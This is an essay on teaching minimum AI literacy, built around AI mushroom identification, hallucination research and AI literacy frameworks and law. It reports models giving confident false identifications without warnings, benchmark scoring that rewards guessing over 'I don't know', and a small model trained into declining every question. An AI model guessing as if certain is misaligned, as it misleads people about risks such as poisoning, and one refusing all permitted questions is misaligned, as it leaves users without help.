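# Teaching the minimum AI literacy: what language models and generated images cannot establish

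## What the tools produce, and what it takes to establish a claim

AI literacy is the knowledge and skills a person needs to use artificial intelligence (AI) systems and judge what they produce. Courses vary widely, and some cover programming, statistics or ethics. The minimum is only what someone needs to know before treating a chatbot's answer, or a picture found online, as a reason to believe something.

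A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT let people use a language model through a chat window. An image generator is a program that turns a written description into a picture. A generated image is a picture that such a program wholly or partly generated, so some or all of what it shows was not recorded by a camera.

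Suppose a person photographs a wild mushroom and asks a chatbot whether it is edible. The chatbot names a species and describes it as good to eat. The person looks up the name, finds a picture that resembles the mushroom, and takes the match as confirmation, but the picture may be a generated image.

In the summer of 2026, a family of three in Wuhan ate wild mushrooms after an AI check of a photograph gave no warning of poison, according to 人民日报健康客户端's *一家三口AI识菇中毒，4岁女童进PICU，专家：不采、不买、不吃野生蘑菇* (2026), a report from the health service of the Chinese newspaper People's Daily. The parent, who claimed years of experience picking mushrooms, had used the AI only as an extra precaution. All three fell ill, and a child needed intensive care. In 2024, 404 Media's *Google Serving AI-Generated Images of Mushrooms Could Have 'Devastating Consequences'* reported that Google's search was showing a generated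 image for the shaggy mane, an edible species, that looked nothing like the real mushroom.

It is much less clear how many poisonings AI causes. Leduc (2026), in *Cueillette de champignons*, reported 211 mushroom poisonings in the French region of Nouvelle-Aquitaine in October 2026, against 74 a year earlier, under a headline blaming AI. Yang (2026), in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning*, reported only that French specialists suspect a link. That is the safer reading, because a good mushroom season would also raise the count. In the second half of 2022, smartphone apps played a part in 30 of 1,923 poisonings in France, and two of those 30 were fatal, according to The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France.

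### How a language model writes an answer

Training starts with text that a program has cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The model picks up a good deal of knowledge this way, because sentences about death cap mushrooms continue with "poisonous" far more often than with "delicious".

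The result can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Dartmouth's *Keywords for AI Literacy* explains that developers therefore train it further on conversations and instructions, and towards responses that people prefer. Many recent models are also trained on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and write out lengthy reasoning before they reply.

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, a selection rule picks one, and the program adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "This mushroom is a" the model gives "chanterelle" a probability of 0.6, "webcap" (a group that includes deadly species) 0.3, and everything else 0.1. A rule that always takes the most likely token prints "chanterelle". A rule that draws at random in proportion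 to the probabilities prints "webcap" three times in ten, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness is allowed. Either way, the reader sees one name and, unless the model goes on to mention the alternative, can't tell that another name also had a substantial probability. The South Gippsland Sentinel-Times' *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* points out that dedicated identification apps have the same weakness, because they reduce a ranked list of probabilities to a single name.

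The 0.6 is also the probability of a word, which may differ from the probability that the thing in the basket is a chanterelle. The writing step doesn't include checking the finished sentence against the world. This is one reason models sometimes hallucinate, which means they present a plausible but false statement as fact.

When the question comes with a photograph, the model converts the picture into numbers and handles them alongside the words. 张 and 胡 (2026), in *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高*, a report for the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, quote specialists who say that a photo recognition program finds the species the photo most resembles, and only then looks up whether that species is poisonous. This describes a dedicated app better than a chatbot, but neither can base its answer on what the photo leaves out. Leduc's examples of missing information are the smell, the firmness of the flesh,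 the exact tint of the gills, and the volva (a sac at the foot of the stem that marks the death cap and often sits below the soil).

### What search and other attached programs add

Many chatbots can use other programs while they write. With web search, the chatbot retrieves documents and adds them to the user's question, and the model then continues this longer text. Dartmouth notes that this may make answers more accurate and that it supplies references. For the person with the mushroom, the references are probably more useful, because they lead to something outside the chat that a human being wrote and signed.

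How much the search helps depends on what it finds. *NoteVQA* (2026), which tests models on questions people ask about pictures in everyday life, shows the steps one model took on a mushroom question. The model's search for reliable and safe identification methods returned two posts in Facebook groups, a Reddit thread, a Quora page and a forager's website. Some of these may be excellent, but a link beside an answer shows only that a page exists. The reader still has to find out who wrote the page and whether it supports the sentence beside the link.

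When a language model uses a calculator or runs code, the figure it gets back comes from a calculation that anyone can repeat to check the arithmetic. The model may still have set up the wrong calculation or copied the result incorrectly.

### How an image generator makes a picture

Many image generators work by removing noise, or random speckle. In training, a program takes a picture with a caption, such as "shaggy mane in grass", and adds speckle to the picture. The model learns to use the speckled picture and the caption to estimate which part is speckle. After training on many pictures, it can do this even when almost nothing of the original is left.

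To make a new picture, the program starts from random noise and a description. The model estimates the noise, the program subtracts some of it, and the two steps repeat until a clean picture remains that fits the description. A different random start gives a different picture for the same description. Other generators build the picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. A camera needs light from an actual scene, but both kinds of generator can make a picture of a shaggy mane without a real mushroom in front of a lens. The generated mushroom has the features that the model associates with the description, and these may be right or wrong.

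A wrong feature in a generated image is easy to miss. Elan Trybuch, secretary of the New York Mycological Society, complained that many generated mushrooms look "close enough" to the real ones, in remarks that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reprinted. A label helps only if it stays with the image. Firstpost reported that the picture Google displayed came from the stock-image site Freepik, which had clearly labeled it as AI-generated. Google's snippet showed the picture without that label.

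### What it takes to establish a claim

To establish a claim is to give enough reason to accept it without further evidence. How much is enough depends on what happens if the claim is false. Let *p* be the probability that "this mushroom is edible" is true, *B* the value of a good meal and *C* the harm of a poisoning. Eating the mushroom makes sense only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that *p* must exceed *C*/(*B* + *C*). If a poisoning is ten thousand times as bad as the meal is good, *p* has to be above 0.9999. For a film recommendation, where a wasted evening is about as bad as an enjoyable one is good, *p* only has to be above 0.5. Answers that are right nine times in ten are therefore reliable enough for choosing a film but far too unreliable for deciding whether to eat a mushroom.

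People ordinarily reach "enough" by one of three routes.

One way to establish a claim is by observation, or by a record that the event itself caused. Someone who digs up the whole mushroom can see whether the stem ends in a volva. A spore print is a record of this kind. The picker leaves the cap on paper overnight, and the falling spores leave a coloured deposit. The poisonous fool's funnel leaves a white print, while the edible miller, which looks much like it, leaves a pink one. Neither the stem nor the print can prove a mushroom safe, but each can rule out a candidate species.

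Another way to establish a claim is through a derivation or test that other people can check. A mathematical proof is the clearest example, and DNA sequencing can similarly help identify fungi. The test must work, and folk tests for poisonous mushrooms that use silver spoons or garlic don't. *Toxic tales from daily life at the Tox* (2026), from the Swiss poison centre Tox Info Suisse, states that no simple chemical test separates poisonous mushrooms from harmless ones.

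That leaves testimony from a source known to be reliable, which is how most people know most things. Switzerland has official mushroom inspection points, and in France Leduc advises pickers to take their entire harvest to a pharmacist trained in mycology or to a local mycological association. Their judgment is worth trusting because they have the right training and can examine the mushroom itself.

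In principle, a chatbot could also count as a reliable source if someone had measured how often it is right on questions of the same kind, and the rate was high enough for the stakes. That may already be true in some subjects. The objection to the mushroom answer is that people have measured the rate for such questions and found it too low.

Whether a mushroom is edible depends on the mushroom, not on how polished a model's paragraph or picture is. Quesma, a company that tested chatbots on photographs of poisonous species, published an answer in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash mistook a brown roll-rim, a deadly mushroom, for a shiitake. The answer covered the cap, gills, margin and stem, and included explanations of how cold, dry weather cracks the cap and why a fungus that lives on wood might seem to grow out of soil, but it contained no warning.

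A true answer can look just as wrong. Quesma found the yellow knight both on Poland's official list of mushrooms for sale and on a list of deadly species, with fatal cases on record. A Polish picker who grew up eating the mushroom would think a chatbot's warning against it was a mistake, though it would be wise to heed the warning.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A tool can usually be right and still be unable to establish a claim. In late 2026 the strongest language models write working software, solve hard mathematical problems and get most everyday questions right. They also identify mushrooms better than many people would guess. Quesma showed nine recent models 360 photographs of 19 poisonous species and asked only what mushroom each photograph showed. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the exact species 64% of the time, while the weakest model, Claude Sonnet 5, managed 17%. Across all the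 models' answers, Quesma found only one error that came with no warning. Xu Peng, a computer scientist whom 张 and 胡 interviewed, acknowledges that AI is now very often right but advises strongly against using it to judge whether a mushroom is poisonous.

The results are worse when the format gives models no way to express doubt. In an earlier Quesma test, models could return only a list of Latin names, and even the two most accurate ones mistook about 12% of the poisonous mushrooms for edible species. A study in *npj Science of Food*, which the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times summarised, tested 12 identification tools on more than 100 photographs. The best failed almost one time in seven, and the worst more than nine times in ten. These errors are partly due to relying on a single photograph, which may not be enough for a human expert either.

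People can misuse these tools through over-reliance, which is accepting a wrong answer, or under-reliance, which is rejecting a right one. If 85 out of 100 answers are right, someone who accepts them all makes 15 mistakes, and someone who rejects them all makes 85. To make fewer than 15, a person has to be able to tell some of the right answers from the wrong ones. A course that teaches blanket distrust moves its pupils from 15 mistakes towards 85, and the correct answers they learn to reject will include warnings about poisonous death cap mushrooms.

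Over-reliance on AI can make people needlessly anxious as well as reckless. Noovo Info's *«Manger du moisi, c’est grave?»* (2026) reports that anxious callers have swamped France's poison centres since Google introduced AI summaries in French search results on 23 July 2026. Some ask about a yoghurt one day past its date, or a salad that had a slug in it. The head of the Paris centre says that in at least half of the calls people mention having consulted Google, ChatGPT or similar tools, and that some apologise for ringing about something that seemed harmless until the AI frightened them. The timing and the callers' accounts make a link to AI plausible, but they do not establish how much of the rise it caused. The extra calls are a problem in Marseille, where callers share a single line with intensive-care doctors who may need an antidote for a patient in a coma.

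Learners also cannot rely on a chatbot's caveats to tell them which of its answers are right. In Quesma's test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra asked for more evidence every time its guess was wrong, but also 88% of the time when its guess was right. Asking for more evidence is good advice about eating mushrooms, but it does very little to show which guesses to believe.

The minimum has five parts, and each applies to the person at the kitchen table. Fluent text can be false, so a confident paragraph about cap and gills does not show that the name is right. Generated images are weak evidence, and the matching picture online may show a mushroom that never existed. Reliability varies by subject. GPT-6 Astra is superb at mathematics but named the exact species in only 32% of the photographs of poisonous mushrooms. Checking means leaving the chat and having someone qualified inspect the whole mushroom,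 including the base. Finally, a person who had never heard of a volva before today cannot tell whether the chatbot's reasons are good, which is a reason to say "I don't know" and not eat the mushroom.

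## Deciding what belongs in the minimum

Those five parts cover much less than the official definitions of AI literacy, most of which also include making things with AI, the ethics of using it and its effects on society. An hour is too short to teach all of that. The official frameworks still matter, because a school or an employer will ask how a short course relates to them. But they give surprisingly little space to the question of whether to believe an answer.

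### How the definition grew

Most later work builds on the definition in *What is AI Literacy?* (2020), by Duri Long and Brian Magerko of the Georgia Institute of Technology. The paper defines AI literacy as a set of abilities to evaluate AI technologies critically, communicate and collaborate with AI, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. Wikipedia's article *AI literacy* still opens with this wording. The paper also lists 17 competencies, from recognising that a device uses AI to understanding how robots sense the world. One of them, knowing which kinds of problem AI handles well or badly, is close to the minimum's point that reliability varies by subject. None is about checking a chatbot's answer, since few people in 2020 had access to a chatbot that gave useful answers.

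A year later Davy Ng and colleagues reviewed 30 papers and sorted the findings under four headings: knowing and understanding AI, using and applying it, evaluating and creating it, and ethical issues. They took the order from Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks educational goals from remembering facts up to evaluating and creating, so evaluation comes late, after learners have mastered the basics. A short course should teach evaluation first, because most people will never build an AI system but may have to decide this week whether to trust an AI system's output.

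### The framework for schools

*Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (OECD / European Union, 2026), better known as the AILit Framework, puts evaluation much earlier. The European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, released the final version of this framework for primary and secondary schools on 18 June 2026. Hillary Rowe (2026), in a post of the same title, reports that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft.

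The framework has 19 competences in four domains. Engage with AI, the foundation for the rest, has seven, which cover recognising AI, describing it without treating it as human, judging its outputs, and understanding recommendations, energy use, bias and ethics. Create with AI, Manage AI (deciding which work to hand over) and Shape AI (examining and improving AI systems) have four each. Every competence has basic, intermediate and advanced levels, with a classroom example for each. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* describes the framework as a common reference that schools can adapt and a complement to the media and AI literacy test planned for the OECD's PISA 2029 assessment.

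Of the 19 competences, only the third under Engage with AI is wholly about judging outputs: "Evaluate whether AI outputs should be accepted, revised or rejected." At the basic level, learners understand why and how to verify what a model produces. At the intermediate level they check outputs against trusted sources, and at the advanced level they justify a decision to accept, revise or reject. A teacher who divided an hour equally among all 19 competences would spend just over three minutes on this one.

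Three other competences deal partly with judging outputs:

- **Create with AI 3**, on getting feedback from AI. Learners compare the replies to two versions of a prompt, and later consider how AI feedback has shaped their own work.
- **Manage AI 4**, on monitoring AI during a project. Learners compare what the AI produced with what they wanted, and correct it or take over.
- **Shape AI 2**, on evaluating AI systems. Learners set criteria for success and test a system against them, which is the nearest the framework comes to measuring how often a tool is right.

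Including these raises the share to four in 19, or about 21%. Counting competences is a crude measure, and it slightly understates checking, which also appears in examples under other competences. Under Manage AI 3, for instance, learners who use AI for parts of a research project have to verify the claims themselves. A school that follows the framework over several years could do a great deal of checking.

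Two parts of the minimum are missing from the 19 competences, however many years a school has to teach them. None of the competences addresses whether a generated image is evidence that something happened or exists. Create with AI 4 mentions "content authenticity", but at all three levels it deals with copyright, attribution and originality. Learners make images under Create with AI 2, where they check whether the picture matches what they had in mind.

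No competence covers noticing that a question is beyond one's own ability to judge, either. Rowe reports that the final version puts more weight on metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). But in all the examples for judging outputs, pupils already have a way to check the output. They compare an AI's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher has just taught, check restaurant recommendations for their home town, and compare interpretations of a historical event with sources they already know to be trustworthy. The person with the mushroom has no such help, and a course built only on examples like these could leave learners overconfident in their own judgement.

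### What other frameworks and the law ask for

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published two AI competency frameworks in 2024. The one for students has 12 competencies in four areas: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and the design of AI systems. The one for teachers has 15, and adds teaching methods and professional development. UNESCO's frameworks give ethics and human control of AI more prominence than the AILit Framework does, and a teacher can cover checking answers under those headings. But none of the student competencies is named for judging an output.

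The US Department of Labor gives the subject the largest share. Its framework, which the law firm Ogletree Deakins dates to 13 February 2026, is voluntary guidance for public workforce and education programmes, with a focus on generative AI. The department's announcement, *US Department of Labor releases AI literacy framework*, describes five content areas and seven principles for teaching them. GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOL Framework Prepares Workers for Human-AI Collaboration* lists the areas: understanding AI principles, exploring uses, directing AI effectively, evaluating outputs, and using AI responsibly. One of the five is about judging outputs. The area on AI principles also helps, because it includes accuracy risks and the role of probability, according to JD Supra's *U.S. Department of Labor Issues AI Literacy Framework*. But the department wrote the framework for people at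 work, so evaluating an output includes refining it into something usable, which does not help someone decide whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

The European Union made AI literacy a legal duty. From February 2025, Article 4 of its AI Act required providers of AI systems (broadly, those who develop them or put them on the market) and deployers (those who use them professionally) to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, point out that neither the Act nor the European Commission specified what was sufficient. However, in its answers to common questions about the original duty, the Commission warned that merely asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient".

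In November 2025 the Commission proposed to weaken Article 4 as part of the "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*, the proposal would have replaced the mandatory duty. The Parliament and the Council kept a duty but softened it. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which they adopted on 8 July 2026, providers and deployers must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. They must take account of what those people already know, where they will use the systems and whom the systems will affect. Under a new sentence, providers and deployers need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy. The legislators said they made the changes because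 a strict duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms.

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* reports that formal enforcement of the literacy duty began six days later. AI Campus, a publicly funded German provider of free courses, welcomes the new wording as a pragmatic adjustment in *EU AI Act* (2026). Velasco and colleagues accept that it lowers the legal risk for companies but argue that it leaves AI literacy as vague as before. They also note that the separate duties on high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, remain. Operators of those systems must still be trained, and human oversight must remain possible.

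Employers no longer have to aim for a "sufficient" result, which is the important change for a course designer. A company can probably comply by running a sensible course without checking whether anyone learned anything. Article 4 doesn't specify whether the course should cover false answers, prompts or data protection. It also doesn't apply to private use, because the Act's definition of a deployer, which 9am quotes in a guide for freelancers, excludes anyone using AI in "a personal non-professional activity". A freelancer drafting a proposal with a chatbot is covered, but the Act doesn't require anyone to train the mushroom picker.

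Velasco and colleagues propose to fill the gap at work with three levels of training. Everyone would learn what AI is and that it can fabricate output. People whose jobs require AI would also learn to interpret and verify what it produces, and people who oversee high-risk systems would learn to spot malfunctions and intervene. This is sensible for an employer, who can decide which staff rely on which systems, but not for the general public. People who only occasionally use a chatbot at home still use it to make decisions about their health and money. Knowing that an answer may be false is of little use to them if they don't know how to check it, so the lowest level of training for the public has to include verification.

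### Facts, practice or critique

A course designer with an hour or two has to choose among facts about how models work, practice in judging outputs, and social and political critique of AI. The frameworks include all three, which avoids the choice.

Facts about AI are useful to teach because they apply to subjects the teacher never mentioned. Someone who understands that a model can write a sentence without checking whether it is true has a reason to be careful when asking about mushrooms, tax or medieval history. The AILit Framework devotes a competence to describing AI accurately, and has learners discuss why phrases such as "AI understands" may mislead.

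Research on who wants to use AI gives this approach some support. *Lower artificial intelligence literacy predicts greater AI receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people with lower AI literacy, defined as objective knowledge about AI, were typically more inclined to use it, contrary to what most people expect. The finding draws on data from several countries and six further studies, according to the abstract, which the blog New Savanna (2025) carries. Tully and colleagues suggest that people who know less are more likely to see AI as magical and feel awe when it does something that seems to need human qualities. The link between literacy and receptivity depended on whether the task seemed to need those qualities.

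If awe makes people keen on AI, explaining how it works might make them more careful, but a difference between people who know more and people who know less doesn't show what an hour of teaching would do. Receptivity also differs from over-reliance. Someone who is enthusiastic about chatbots can still check their answers conscientiously, and someone who dislikes them can still believe the first answer they get. A teacher who takes falling enthusiasm as success may only have taught under-reliance.

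Practice has learners do what they will have to do later, which is look at an answer, decide whether to accept it, and then check whether they were right. A teacher can see who has improved, which is much harder with attitudes. But learners may pick up the peculiarities of the examples. They learn to say "wrong" every time if every answer in the exercise is wrong, or to spot only the mistakes of last year's models if the examples come from those models. They also need some facts to apply what they learned to other cases.

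Some critics first ask whether people should use these products at all. Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and her colleagues call for "critical AI literacies". In *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (2025), they compare the spread of AI to that of tobacco and combustion engines, which societies also took up without enough thought. They argue that universities have a duty to counter the industry's marketing and hype and to protect expertise and critical thinking. On this view, a course that teaches people to use chatbots well concedes too much because it takes their use for granted. Learners would also need to be able to ask what "AI" refers to in a given claim, who profits from the claim, and whether to refuse to use the technology.

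Much of this is right. Someone who has never considered refusing to use AI will look for a better prompt when they should call a mycologist. The AILit Framework partly agrees. Rowe explains that its learners should be able to decide when not to use AI, and that refusal can be a responsible choice. But critique alone doesn't help anyone tell true answers from false ones. Knowing an organisation's motives doesn't establish whether its chatbot is right about death caps, because a selfish company may sell an accurate one and a well-meaning public body may publish a bad one.

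Educators disagree about whether practical skill and ethics can be taught separately. Michael Rowe, in *More than prompting, more than ethics*, argues that technical skill without judgement is reckless and that ethical awareness without practical skill is powerless. The textbook chapter *Evaluating AI Outputs and Interactions* separates the two, as the Department of Labor does. It covers how to judge an output's accuracy, bias and relevance, and leaves privacy and other questions of responsible use to the next chapter. Rowe is probably right about a whole education, but a teacher who tries to cover everything in an hour will have only three minutes for each topic.

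Learners should spend most of the time practicing, because they may face a real decision the same evening. The minimum should include facts only when they explain why a check is necessary. It should also include one question from the critical tradition: who says this tool is reliable, and what do they gain if I believe it? The question takes a minute to teach and applies to every AI product.

### Who writes and pays for the courses

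The Commission names CodeAI, a US education non-profit formerly known as Code.org, among the supporters of the AILit Framework. Rostan reports in *Your AILit Framework is Here!* that CodeAI managed the coordination, research and drafting, and that the Commission co-funded the work. Rostan's article was partly the work of AI agents, according to its disclaimer, so the details deserve some caution. CodeAI's donors have long included Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

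Companies are more visible in adult training. Velasco and colleagues describe a British programme in which the government works with Google, Microsoft and IBM to train 10 million workers by 2030. Its free website offers short courses developed by industry, and people who finish them earn a government-backed digital badge. In the United States, the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union, announced a training academy in July 2025 with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some training does not depend on AI developers. The University of Helsinki and the education company MinnaLearn have run the free course Elements of AI since 2018, and more than a million people have completed it.

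Critics mainly object to the purpose of such training. Velasco and colleagues write that corporate courses aim at productivity, so a worker may become fluent in prompting and still fail to recognise when a model's output is misleading. They add that the market rewards courses that look compliant, whether or not anyone learns from them, and they found no published evidence that any programme does what Article 4 requires. Guest and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that an industry that profits from AI adoption is poorly placed to teach people whether to adopt it.

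Tully and colleagues' paper complicates the critics' case. Its abstract suggests that companies may gain by marketing to people with lower AI literacy, and that efforts to demystify AI may reduce its appeal. If so, a chatbot company that funds AI literacy courses would be paying to make its own product less attractive. In *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), the American Marketing Association asks marketers to consider when excitement starts to mislead customers, and people who design sponsored courses face the same question.

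Part of the reply is that companies have money most schools lack and know their products' faults better than outsiders do. Public control can also limit their influence. In Britain, a government benchmark sets the standard for the courses. The American teachers' union presented its academy as a way to put teachers in charge of how AI is introduced in classrooms. The AILit Framework went through a large public consultation, and anyone may adapt it for free.

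The AILit Framework contains evidence for both sides. In one advanced example, learners examine how "streak" counts and overly agreeable replies in chatbots might be there to keep people using them. A text written purely to promote AI products would hardly include that. But eight of the 19 competences are about creating with AI or managing work with it, while only one is wholly about judging what it produces. That emphasis may reflect what schools asked for as much as what donors wanted.

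Who paid for a course is therefore a reason to look at it closely, but not enough reason to reject it. A buyer can learn more by checking whether the course shows the sponsor's product giving a wrong answer, and whether it includes a task where the right decision is to close the chat. A course that does neither is mostly a product tutorial, whoever paid for it.

### Three tests for a short course

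An hour is too short to cover every worthwhile topic, so a designer needs a way to decide which good topics to leave out. A topic should be included only if it changes a decision, still applies after the next model release and can be tested.

An item changes a decision if, in some realistic case, learning it would lead someone to believe or do something different and be better off for it. "AI is all around us" is true but doesn't change any decision. The energy used to train a model may affect whether a person wants to use it, but it doesn't affect whether a particular answer is true.

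One test for including an item is whether it will remain true as models improve. Most people who take a short course will never take the update, so they will keep any rule that becomes outdated. The AILit Framework has a problem here because one of its knowledge statements is that AI simulates critical thinking and originality but lacks them. Pupils who take this as a claim about what AI can do will soon see a model solve a mathematical problem their teacher can't, and they may then discard the sound advice they learned with it.

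An item can be tested if a teacher can set a task on which people who have learned it do better than people who haven't. The task has to include right answers as well as wrong ones, or a learner who rejects everything will get full marks.

These tests favour private decisions over public ones, and Guest and colleagues could fairly object to that. A school's decision whether to buy a chatbot for every pupil may matter more than one pupil's decision whether to believe one answer. The bias is defensible in a minimum for everybody, because everybody has to judge answers and few people choose what a school buys. The people who do choose need a longer course with much more critique.

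The minimum should leave out "count the fingers", a popular tip for spotting generated images. The tip changes a decision, since a hand with six fingers is a good reason to distrust a photograph, and it is very easy to test. But it is out of date, because early image generators often got hands wrong and current ones seldom do. It now does harm, because a learner who counts five fingers may take the picture as genuine. The ease of testing makes this worse, since a teacher who uses old pictures can still record excellent results.

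"How tokens work" has a better chance of lasting, since language models have generally produced text in tokens through many generations, and a teacher can test whether learners remember it. But knowing it changes no decision. A person can explain how a program cuts "chanterelle" into fragments and still eat a mushroom because a chatbot called it a chanterelle. A fluent answer is no sign that anything has checked it. That consequence of the mechanism does change decisions, so it belongs in the minimum, and the diagram of tokens can go in a handout for anyone who is curious. The sentence should not be shortened to "Chatbots never check anything", which is easier to remember but false of a chatbot that searches the web or runs code.

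"Open the cited source" passes all three. It changes a decision when the page doesn't support the sentence beside the link, or turns out to be an anonymous post. Better models will make such failures rarer, but where a mistake could be fatal, a reader will still want to know who is responsible for the claim. To test the item, a teacher can hand out answers with links, only some of which support the text, and watch who opens them and what they conclude. For the person with the mushroom, the item should also include checking the author's expertise, because a page can support the chatbot's answer even if its author knows nothing about mushrooms.

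## Teaching why a fluent answer can be false

The first part of minimum AI literacy is knowing that fluent text can be false. A learner who hears only that may distrust every answer, or forget the warning the next time a chatbot is right. Knowing where false answers come from helps, because some questions are much more likely than others to produce them.

### Where false answers come from

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

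Kalai and colleagues trace such errors first to the base model, the model developers have after the first stage of training, before they train it to answer questions. Their argument starts with an easier task than writing, which is sorting a list of plausible statements about birthdays, half of them true and half false. A base model can sort the list by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above some cut-off. They proved that, apart from small corrections, the share of false statements a base model writes is at least twice the share it sorts wrongly. If it missorts 10% of the list, about 20% or more of what it writes will be false.

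Sorting correct answers from incorrect ones is easy where there is a pattern. A model can learn spelling from examples because new words mostly follow the same patterns as old ones. Birthdays have no pattern, so memorising ten thousand of them doesn't help with the next one. The model can only get a birthday right if the training text contained it.

Nobody can list the birthdays that the training text left out, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how much is missing. Suppose a picker has gathered 100 mushrooms, and 20 of them belong to species that turned up only once. Many one-off finds suggest that there is a lot still to find, and the method uses their share to estimate that the next mushroom has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species the picker has never found.

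The same reasoning gives a minimum error rate for a base model. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. This is because the share of facts that appear once indicates how many never appeared at all, and for those the model can do little better than pick one date out of 365. The model may still get the facts that appeared once right.

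The full result subtracts three corrections from the share of facts seen once. Let *s* be that share, *N* the number of training examples and *E* the number of possible wrong answers to each question. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ. Here δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies, and ordinary first-stage training keeps it small. For birthdays, *E* is 364, so with 100 million training examples the first two corrections lower the 20% by only about two percentage points.

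Learners can use the result without learning the formula. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because so many pages give it. A local councillor's birthday may be on one page or none, so a chatbot is more likely to get it wrong, even though its answer can look exactly like the one about Einstein.

Besides rare facts, false answers can come from mistakes in the training text, which a model may repeat, or from a model being badly suited to the task. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because it receives the word in fragments rather than letter by letter. A related model that writes out its reasoning spelled the word first and correctly counted one. Better models can eliminate this kind of error, but reasoning cannot supply a fact that nobody recorded, such as a person's birthday.

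Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof that it is. The proof puts all possible models in a numbered list and constructs a set of correct answers that differs from the first model's output on the first question, the second model's on the second, and so on, so every model is wrong somewhere. Kalai and colleagues hold that only base models have to hallucinate. Their counterexample is a program that answers some questions from a fixed table or with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to all others.

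Both can be right, because the proof counts any output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". It also shows only that each model fails on some question, which could be one in a billion. "Chatbots will always make mistakes" is probably true, but it is a poor thing to teach because it doesn't help anyone decide what to check.

### Why further training leaves the guessing in place

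A developer could train a model to say "I don't know" about the councillor. Further training removes some errors, such as popular misconceptions, but models still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how developers score models. They examined ten popular benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit.

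If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a model with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points by answering and 0 by declining. Guessing raises the average score whenever the model has any chance of being right, so a developer who selects models by their scores will tend to select models that guess.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence level *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering scores *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper mistakenly prints 2). A guess at 20% confidence then scores 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 on average, so declining is better. An answer at 80% confidence scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it is worth giving.

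This is the rule for eating the mushroom again, with lost points in place of a poisoning.

A class can try both scoring rules in five minutes. The teacher asks ten obscure questions and gives a point for each right answer, and everyone writes something for all ten. Then the teacher asks ten more and takes off three points for each mistake, and students start leaving blanks. Older learners may remember the effect from school, since the American SAT used to take off marks for wrong answers and several Indian entrance exams have done the same.

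The mathematics of the scoring is beyond dispute, but its role in real models is harder to establish. Kalai and colleagues did not test whether models stop guessing when a developer changes the benchmarks. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, so they should know what developers compete on, but blaming benchmarks the whole industry uses is also convenient for a company whose models guess.

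### What happens when developers reward "I don't know"

Experiments in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) suggest that changing the reward changes a model's behaviour, but can also reduce the number of questions it gets right. The researchers trained small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned an amount that the researchers varied. One model, Qwen-3-4B, originally got 67.5% right and 32.5% wrong. After training with a reward of 0.3 for declining, it got only 10.3% wrong, but its share of right answers also fell, to 48.0%, because it declined 41% of the questions. About 82% of the answers it gave were right.

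A smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, trained with the same reward, learned to decline every question. This scored higher than answering everything would have, since the model was wrong more often than right, but it made the model useless. The test had only about 100 questions, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the tradeoff between making fewer mistakes and giving fewer answers is still clear.

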